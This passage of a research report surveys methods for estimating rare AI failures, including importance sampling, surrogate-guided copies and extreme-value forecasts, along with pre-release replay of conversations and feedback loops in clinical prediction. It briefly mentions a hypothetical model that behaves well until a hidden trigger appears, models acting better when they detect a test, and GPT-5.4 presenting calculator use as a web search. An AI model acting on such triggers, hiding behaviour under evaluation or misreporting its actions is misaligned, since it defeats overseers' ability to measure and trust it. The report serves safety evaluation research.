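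Choosing α means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger, which is a judgement about safety rather than statistics. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. At values that high, a useless estimator can beat an informative one. At α = 3, an estimator that always reports certain failure has a loss of less than 0.5 per target, while one that reports half the true rate has a loss of 0.5. But the first estimator would give every model the same score, so it couldn't help anyone choose which to release. A developer could also pick whichever α favours a convenient estimator, so the people who will rely on the estimate should agree on α before they see the results.

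These tests are weaker evidence about the rarest targets than the tables suggest. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate used as its true probability has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5, though it still beat QLD when they gave more weight to the rarer remaining targets.

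### Estimating without running any inputs

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They study multilayer perceptrons (simpler networks than transformers) with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

Their program starts from the known input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it. It describes each distribution by its *cumulants*. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure how the distribution departs from a normal one. Multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants by an exact rule, but the nonlinear step needs an approximation. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinear steps, they prove that the fastest version can reach a given, sufficiently small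 error with about n times less computation than random sampling, where n is the network's width. This advantage is guaranteed only for wide enough networks.

One test of the method on rare events estimated how often a value inside a network of width 256 exceeds 3. For probabilities near 1.8 in a million, the method's relative error was below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that accuracy, roughly 1,100 times as many.

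Much of the gain comes from the third cumulant, which measures skew. A normally distributed value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. A third cumulant of 0.1 raises this to about 0.19%. At 5 standard deviations, the same correction triples the estimate, which is a sign that the approximation is breaking down. Wu and colleagues found that at low enough probabilities no method did much better than estimating zero.

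Frontier language models differ greatly from this setting. Training gives their weights structure that random weights lack, they use attention as well as perceptron layers, and nobody has a formula for the texts they receive as input. Depth is also a problem, because the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers and width 256. Wu and colleagues think that extending the method to trained networks would probably require a record of how training shaped the weights. The result shows that calculation can beat sampling on rare events in at least one kind of network, but evaluators can't yet use the method on a deployed model.

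### Real inputs have no formula

Even a perfect estimator of this kind gives a failure rate only for the input distribution the evaluator specifies. The essay *Low Probability Estimation*, by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argues that this severely limits its practical use. Suppose a model fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three appear together in 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, they do so in 2 of 10,000 prompts, which is 25 million times as often. The failure rate therefore depends on how people write prompts, which can't be determined by analyzing the model alone.

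According to the essay, the centre replies that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. A model that plans to misbehave when it sees a certain signal must have some idea of how likely the signal is. But after a year at the centre, the essay's author could not work out what it means in general for a model to "know" such a probability, and doubts that a model knows how often it will misbehave by accident. The objection seems right for accidental failures, because they involve no plan from which to extract a probability.

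A very low estimate can also mislead even when it is correct. The essay repeats an example from Paul Christiano, the centre's founder, of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The chance of those factors appearing is practically zero under any input distribution an evaluator could write down today. Once somebody publishes them, anyone can trigger the failure, including an adversary.

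### Training a model to lower its estimated failure rate

An estimate can also serve as a training signal. In *adversarial training*, developers search for an input that makes the model fail, train the model to respond correctly to it, and repeat. Wu and Hilton argue that this is a special case of minimising an estimated failure probability. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, it is a weighted sum over the failing inputs that the search found. Training can lower this sum directly only by changing the model's behaviour on those inputs, as adversarial training does. The weights give priority to the likelier inputs. Training needs a smooth substitute for the sum, such as one based on the target's logit, because a tiny change in the model's parameters usually leaves the set of failures unchanged.

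The more general version can use any estimate that varies smoothly with the model's parameters, including one from extrapolation. Training could then reduce failures that nobody has found. The essay also suggests having the adversary look for a distribution of inputs with a high estimated failure rate, instead of a single failing input. Its author expects such distributions to be very hard to construct.

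The mathematical link is sound, but no experiment has used it to make a rare failure rarer. Wu and Hilton present the argument without training a model. Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks to maximise a calculated estimate of their accuracy, and these networks were often more accurate than ones trained in the standard way. Correct answers are common, so this result supports training on an estimate but not the claim about rare failures. Wu and colleagues used their sample-free estimate to train a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16, which worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random samples.

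Training a model to lower an estimate of its failure rate can also lower the estimate without making the model safer. In the QLD example, a high *a* and a dangerous *b* each occurred in 10 of 65,536 inputs, and QLD's estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ was right if they were independent. Suppose training halves both counts, which cuts the estimate to a quarter, but also makes the dangerous *b* appear in 1% of the inputs that still have a high *a*. The true failure rate is then about 8 × 10⁻⁷, more than 30 times what it was before training. Another 65,536 random inputs would probably contain no failures, so testing them wouldn't reveal the increase. Developers who train on one estimator therefore need to judge the result with another that doesn't rest on the same assumption about the tail.

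## Rare language-model failures across repeated answers and large deployments

Wu and Hilton's methods vary only the input, but a deployed model can also occasionally fail on a prompt it usually answers safely. The model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so a few of the many answers it could give to the same prompt may be harmful.

According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in the number of harmful answers they would give in a large deployment. In a test with 9,000 answers per model, the ratio between the models' failure rates depended on what counted as a failure, partly because broader definitions included gibberish.

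### Asking the same question 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Each model answered every request once by always choosing the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times by random sampling. Another language model, the judge, scored every answer, and answers that scored at least 0.75 out of 1 counted as harmful.

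| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the single-answer test, the last four models differ by at most four requests, too few to rank them reliably. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful answers to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B.

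The 74% is not the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were harmful. If a random answer to a request is harmful with probability s, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries is 1 − (1−s)ᵏ. With s at 1 in 10,000, this is 63% after 10,000 tries. Someone who asks once is very unlikely to get a harmful answer, but a person can use a simple program to ask 10,000 times.

Mistakes by the judge also accumulate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower rate. Even if all of that model's flagged answers were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the rate would be about 2 in 100,000. That rate could not explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

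### Sampling from a copy that fails more often

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it is still too few to measure a probability well below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They draw k answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then average the weighted results, as in off-policy evaluation:

estimate of s = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ) / k

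Here h is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, and the weight w is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A program with access to both models can calculate each probability by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy once in ten, and each harmful answer from the copy has a weight of 0.001. Then 500 answers from the copy give a relative error of about 13%, while plain sampling from the original would need about 560,000 answers to match it.

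In practice the weights vary, which makes the saving smaller. If the original gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the copy does, the answer's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A copy that fails often but whose answers are unlike the original's therefore gives poor estimates. Angell and colleagues choose among candidate copies using a version of the cross-entropy method, which favours copies that produce different harmful answers in roughly the same relative proportions as the original.

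They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers, because estimates from 500 to 1,000 of the copy's answers generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. But at a probability of 1 in 10,000, those ordinary answers contain only one harmful answer on average, so the reference estimate has a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. The agreement is good evidence that the method is accurate for probabilities of 1 in 1,000 or higher, but weak evidence for its much lower estimates.

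The method also worked in a test on ordinary questions that invited flattery or made-up facts. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the bad answers were rarer.

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings were safe, the average over all 25 would be 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original. Plain sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

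An evaluator can therefore measure the risk of one wording precisely and still know very little about the risk of the question across its possible wordings. The model that wrote the rewordings refused to reword four requests related to biosecurity, so the test omits some of the most serious topics.

### Looking for a failure without an example of it

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that building and tuning the altered copy requires examples of the failure, and that finding them may be as hard as solving the original problem.

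The circularity is less serious for familiar failures. Angell and colleagues tuned their method with harmful answers from candidate copies that already failed often, so they did not have to wait for the original model to fail. This is possible when people already know how to provoke the behaviour, but it may not be possible for a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, replaces the examples with a *surrogate*, a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. The program can calculate the surrogate even when no failure occurs. For example, if the failure is that a software agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the surrogate could be the probability that the model gives to a delete command at each step. The program repeatedly samples from the copy, then changes it to raise the surrogate, with a penalty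 for moving away from the original model.

The penalty is needed because a copy can fail often and still give bad estimates. Let r be the share of the copy's answers that are failures, and N the number of answers sampled. Let D measure how unevenly the copy has raised the probabilities of the different ways to fail. It is zero if the copy has multiplied them all by the same factor. Then

relative error = √[ ((1−r)/r + D/r) / N ]

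When r is 25%, N is 128 and D is zero, the error is 15%. If D is 10, the error rises to 58%. Strong optimization of the surrogate raises r, but it can also raise D by concentrating on the few kinds of failure that are easiest to reach. The program tracks the effective sample size and strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were harmless stand-ins for failures, such as a particular token appearing in a continuation of "Once upon a time". To measure the true probabilities of these events without waiting for them to happen, they sampled about a million ordinary continuations. In each one, they added up the probability that the model gave to the token at every step until the token first appeared. The average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability.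 For one event with a probability of 4 in a billion, the estimate had a relative error of 0.74%, although the token had less than a 1% chance of appearing even once in all the continuations.

For token events in GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method, including training the copy, needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of plain sampling. For 50-token continuations, it needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 15 for events rarer than 10⁻⁷.

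The gains were smaller for more complicated events. The method cut computation by a factor of at most 35 when three tokens had to appear in a set order, and at most 11 when they could appear in any order. These events were also more common, with probabilities above one in a million, so there was less computation to save. Training a copy takes as much computation as about 46,000 ordinary runs, so plain sampling needed less computation for the most common of these events.

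The surrogates in these tests were also unusually good, because they were built from the probabilities of the tokens that defined the event. Most real failures have no such direct signal. A surrogate that is too broad mainly wastes samples. In the software agent example, the copy would produce many harmless deletions, which the program would score as zero. A surrogate that is too narrow is more dangerous. If the agent could also destroy data by overwriting it, a copy trained only on delete commands might rarely overwrite data, and the estimate would usually be too low. The evaluator doesn't need an example of the failure to use this method, but does need a good idea of what the failure would look like.

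Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, search the space of answers without training a copy. Their method applies the same kind of random search as MHIS, but to answers instead of inputs:

1. Start with an ordinary answer and give it a score, such as how hard it is to read.
2. Cut the answer at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours high scores.
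4. Repeat this many times, with stronger and stronger preferences for high scores, then reweight all the answers to the original model.

They tested this on a very small model trained to write children's stories, estimating how often it wrote text that was difficult to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, theirs could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Some of the hardest texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, yet the model gave them a fairly high probability. Some estimates of the smallest probabilities still changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the number of steps.

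Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on five token events with known probabilities, giving Dorman and colleagues' method 1.38 times as much computation.

| True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Dorman and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

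The random search never found the three rarest events, and Yang and colleagues warn that it can miss them even when it passes the standard convergence checks. But Yang and colleagues did not tune the search for each event, and other settings might have worked better. Another advantage of Dorman and colleagues' method is that it needs only the model's answers, so an outside evaluator could use it on a commercial model if the service lets them continue a partly written answer.

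### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

These methods estimate the risk of one query at a time, but a deployed model receives billions of queries, and the most dangerous may be unlike any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, predicts how dangerous the worst query will be. The paper uses the term *elicitation probability* for s above, the probability that a query produces a given behaviour.

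Their method measures this probability for perhaps 1,000 queries and extrapolates from the highest values. It first converts each elicitation probability s to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln s)

The score rises with s and has no upper limit. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, states that under fairly general conditions the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the *Gumbel* type. The chance that a random query scores above a high value ψ then falls exponentially:

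P(score above ψ) ≈ e^(aψ + b), with a below zero

Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln P(score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Among n queries, the highest score should be near the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting the probability to 1/n gives −ln n = aψ + b, so

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The program fits a and b to the ten highest test scores, uses the fit to calculate ψ(n) for the planned number of queries, and converts ψ(n) back to s with s = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

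Suppose the elicitation probability is above 10⁻⁶ for one test query in 100 and above 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4. If ψ follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor of 2/3.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
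| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Each of the 1,000 test queries would be unlikely to produce a failure if asked once, but according to the forecast, a larger deployment will probably include a query that fails fairly often. The forecast line is fitted to only ten points, so its slope is uncertain. The forecast for 100,000 queries increases from 1.7% to 4.4% if the scores rise a third faster than the line implies, and falls to 0.5% if they rise a third slower.

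Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all test and deployment sizes.

They also compared their method with a log-normal fit, which uses the mean and spread of all the scores instead of only the highest ones. The log-normal fit underestimated the risk in 72% of cases and the Gumbel fit in 34%. The average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude for the log-normal fit and 1.7 for the Gumbel fit. An average of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is hard to reconcile with most forecasts being within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside that range were wrong by more than three orders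 of magnitude on average.

The worst query is not the only source of risk. The chance of at least one failure when a model answers each of n queries once is

1 − (1−s₁)(1−s₂)…(1−sₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues used a test of 1,000 queries to forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

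The assumption of a Gumbel tail has only partial support. Jones and colleagues justify it by an analogy with how language models improve with training, and by the straight lines they saw in much, but not all, of their data. Their longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six. The line in the worked example would put the worst of a billion queries at 45%, but the tests don't show whether the line continues that far.

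In a related forecast, Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The forecast was accurate, but the test was fairly easy because a random split leaves rewordings of nearly every request in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

### Replaying real conversations before release

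Developers have records of what users ask, which most outside researchers lack. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such records. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes past conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the old model's last answer from each and has the new model write another. The share of new answers with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release.

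OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The researchers also compared the replays with the company's older tests, which used deliberately difficult prompts. In cases that both methods covered and where the rate of a fault changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, and the older tests 54%.

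However, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model. They were closer for 11 of the 20 faults. Among the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer for eight. Faults that change this much matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was also an underestimate. The replays predicted that the model would use a browser tool as a calculator and present this as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers. The actual rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2 per 100,000.

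Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors by having GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference between the replayed and actual rates had to come from the replay system, such as search tools that behaved differently. Problems with the replay system accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay system more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

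For software agents, a realistic replay also has to imitate files, websites and other tools. OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools and gave it extra information, including the original files. A program then did little better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones.

Replays count failures directly, so a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million replays. OpenAI does not expect replays to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. An evaluator could try to measure rarer failures by estimating an elicitation probability for each replayed conversation and extrapolating from the highest probabilities. The papers test these steps separately, so the accuracy of the combination is unknown.

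### When the estimates carry over to real use

All the forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the ones in the test. OpenAI's results suggest that this is roughly true of ordinary users from one model to the next. It is less likely to be true of attackers, who change their queries when they find something that works. Suppose one in a billion ordinary queries causes a failure. If one query in 100,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time, the overall rate is about 1 in 10 million, or 100 times what a forecast based on ordinary queries would predict. Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of a change in queries, because they drew their test and deployment queries from the same source.

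The judge also has to make errors far less often than the model gives harmful answers. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 99% of the flagged answers are harmless. People can read the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, but they won't see the harmful answers that the judge missed. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided using a judge by measuring the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. This takes little compute and is exact, but it misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test they sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the keyword, and the forecasts were still accurate.

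Importance sampling requires the probability of each token under both models, and the methods of Angell and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues also alter the model. Outsiders can therefore use these methods only on models whose weights are available. Outsiders can replay conversations more easily. When OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, instead of its own records, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

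Long answers are a problem even for developers with full access. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and every token of it contributes to the weight. Suppose each token's weight has a mean square of 1.01. The formula for long sequences in off-policy evaluation then gives an effective sample size of 37% of the number of answers for 100 tokens, and practically zero for 10,000. Angell and colleagues give a version of their formula for reasoning models, but they tested only models that answer directly.

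Finally, a model may behave better when it detects a test. Importance sampling does not correct for this, since it estimates how the original model would respond to the test prompt. Replayed conversations give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of those from traditional evaluations. This is good evidence that replays look like ordinary use to the model. But replays can only reproduce situations that have already occurred, so they would not expose Hilton's hypothetical model that misbehaves only from 2032.

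## Deployment records in which prevention hides the risk

Deployment records can mislead evaluators when people act on warnings. A successful warning prevents the outcome it predicted, so the records show a dangerous case that ended well, and evaluators who rely on them will underestimate the danger. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop. Its example is a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon need readmission. A high score leads staff to arrange follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the prediction looks wrong.

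### An alarm that switches itself off

Suppose a hospital alarm flags 1,000 patients a year, each with a 30% risk of death if nobody intervenes. Treatment prevents 80% of the deaths, so 60 patients die instead of 300. The hospital then retrains the alarm on that year's records, in which 6% of these patients died. If the alarm's threshold is a predicted risk of 10%, it no longer flags similar patients. The next year they go without treatment, and 300 die. Retraining on that year's records makes the alarm flag such patients again, and the cycle repeats, with 240 avoidable deaths every second year.

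Keeping older records slows the cycle but doesn't end it, as with a learning agent's replay buffer. If the hospital starts with the records of 1,000 such patients from before the alarm and adds new records each year, the average death rate drops below 10% after six years. The alarm then stops for a year, until new deaths push the average back up. In the long run, patients go unprotected about one year in six.

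If doctors adjust treatment to the score, the score can instead settle at a level that understates the untreated risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score might settle at 30%, which prompts just enough treatment to keep the risk at 30%. Researchers call such a score performatively stable because retraining no longer changes it (*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, 2026). The score is accurate for the treatment the patient receives, but that is less treatment than a 50% risk would justify.

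### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

The best-known case comes from a study in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one program produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent asthma patients home.

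Neural networks were the most accurate models in the study, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what similar patterns they contained. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the study. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. They suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these patterns too.

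An expert can delete the asthma term from a readable model or reverse its sign, but neither change shows how much risk asthmatic patients would face without intensive care. With the term deleted, the model scores them like otherwise similar patients without asthma, which probably still understates their risk. Measuring the true risk would mean withholding intensive care, and Caruana's slides for *Transparent ML* (2017) state that collecting such data would be unethical. Readability also helps only when the error looks implausible. A doctor will notice a model that treats asthma as protective, but may not notice one that halves the danger of a condition known to be harmful.

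### How much damage the records suffer

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that success would undermine prognostic models, which predict how a patient's illness will develop. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with the records of 130,000 patients. In one simulation, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods and trained a model to predict deaths. They then changed some correctly predicted deaths in the next period to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the warnings, and retrained the model.

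When 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining cut the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, from 0.44 to 0.27. The researchers set the threshold each time to catch 90% of deaths. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

This is a surprisingly large drop for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also turned 1% of correct all-clears into deaths, representing patients whom staff neglected because the model rated them safe. If 5% of patients would otherwise have died, this adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, while the warnings prevent about two. The added deaths are hard to predict because they occur among patients who looked safe. Average specificity was 0.60 for a model that had no effect on care and 0.48 for one that did, and making ten times as many warnings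 effective lowered it only to 0.41. The simulation is therefore good evidence that using a model can spoil its training data, but weaker evidence about how much of the damage comes from successful prevention.

An alarm for one condition can also distort the records used to predict another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney-injury alarm that prevented some later deaths. When half of its correct warnings worked, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data for a new mortality model became survivals. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

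Real alarms probably prevent far fewer than 80% of deaths. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of the sepsis alarm TREWS in 6,877 patients at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. If the quick response caused the whole difference, patients with a risk of about 18% would appear in the records with a risk of about 14%. The true effect could be smaller, because nobody randomised which alerts got a quick response.

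### Why a good alarm can look inaccurate

Prevention also distorts the evaluation of a model that nobody retrains. Suppose the hospital in the worked example has another 9,000 patients, each with a 1% risk, of whom 90 die. Without treatment, the alarm would flag 300 of the 390 patients who die, or 77%. Treatment cuts deaths among flagged patients to 60, so the alarm flags only 60 of the 150 who die, or 40%. The alarm still identifies high-risk patients as well as before, but an evaluator who looks only at outcomes might withdraw it.

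Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found a similar distortion in simulations. When the alarm raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the share of adverse outcomes it appeared to catch was about 40% too low. The share of its alerts that appeared correct was about 65% too low. They correct for this by estimating what would have happened without the alarm. For the flagged patients,

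risk without the alarm = observed risk + (deaths prevented / patients flagged)

In the example, this is 6% + 240/1,000, or 30%. The records don't contain the number of prevented deaths, so the evaluator has to estimate it from how many more patients received treatment and how well the treatment works. In the simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones.

When protection is very effective, a small error in its estimated effectiveness can greatly change the corrected risk. If treatment prevents a share e of deaths and everyone flagged receives it, the untreated risk is the observed risk divided by 1 − e. An observed risk of 6% implies an untreated risk of 20% if e is 70%, 30% if e is 80%, and 60% if e is 90%. For the same observed failure rate, raising a safeguard's assumed effectiveness from 99% to 99.9% increases the estimated danger tenfold. If the safeguard stops every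 failure, the observed risk is zero and the formula can't be used to calculate the risk without it.

A fall in accuracy after deployment can therefore mean that the model helped patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove this for a simple setting with two groups of patients. If a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats the high-risk group, a drop in how well the model ranks patients by risk means that the treatment helped. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only the high-risk group, the same drop means that low-risk patients are worse off. They also prove that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after deployment has not changed those outcomes.

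High accuracy can conceal harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will die soon. These tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the patients die sooner without it, which makes the model appear more accurate. Stable accuracy is also hard to interpret when predictions can change treatment. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that models at two German hospitals ranked patients almost as well in live use as on old records, scoring 94.2% and 94.8% respectively. This could mean the models were robust, or that staff seldom changed treatment because of them.

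### Learning from lenient decision-makers

In the selective labels problem described at the start of this report, the outcomes of detained defendants are missing. The outcomes of released defendants can also mislead, because judges often know things that the data omit. If a judge releases defendants with long criminal records only when they bring a supportive family to the hearing, a model trained on the people released will underestimate the risk of the defendants with long records who were detained.

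Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, make use of the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges:

| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 84 |
| Algorithm, applied to the lenient judge's cases | 700 | 65 |

To produce the last row, the evaluator starts with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released and counts as detained the 200 whom the algorithm rates most dangerous. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are on record. At the same release rate, the algorithm has 65 failures and the strict judge has 84.

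The same figures show how dangerous the strict judge's extra detainees are. The lenient judge released 200 more people and had 51 more failures to appear, a rate of about 26% among the additional people. This assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would.

Both calculations need cases to be randomly assigned to judges, since otherwise the lenient judge may have had easier cases. The comparison with the algorithm also assumes that the algorithm would detain the 100 people even the lenient judge detained. If it would release 30 of them in place of 30 others, its failures could rise to as many as 95, and the strict judge might be better. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when judges use unrecorded information, evaluators may be able to give only a range.

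Differences in leniency don't help with cases that everyone decides the same way. For these, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating consistent human decisions as a sign that the experts are right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that the usual alternative, extrapolating from other cases, requires strong assumptions. Relying on the experts' agreement is reasonable for deciding what to do, but it can't show whether they overestimate the danger.

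### Four ways to recover the hidden risk

Hospitals can record every intervention and the reason for it. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend this, because without it nobody can tell which outcomes a model changed. But the record alone doesn't reveal the untreated risk. Suppose 30% of 1,000 flagged patients would die without treatment. Doctors treat 900 of them and leave out 100 who look healthier than their test results suggest. If ten of those 100 die, a model trained only on untreated patients will estimate the risk at 10% instead of 30%.

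Adding treatment to the model as another variable can make the treatment look harmful, as in the earlier example of fluids for severely ill patients. *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), a reply to Lenert and colleagues, argues that developers should instead use causal inference methods to estimate the risk if nobody intervenes. These methods need records of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no test can confirm that the records are this complete.

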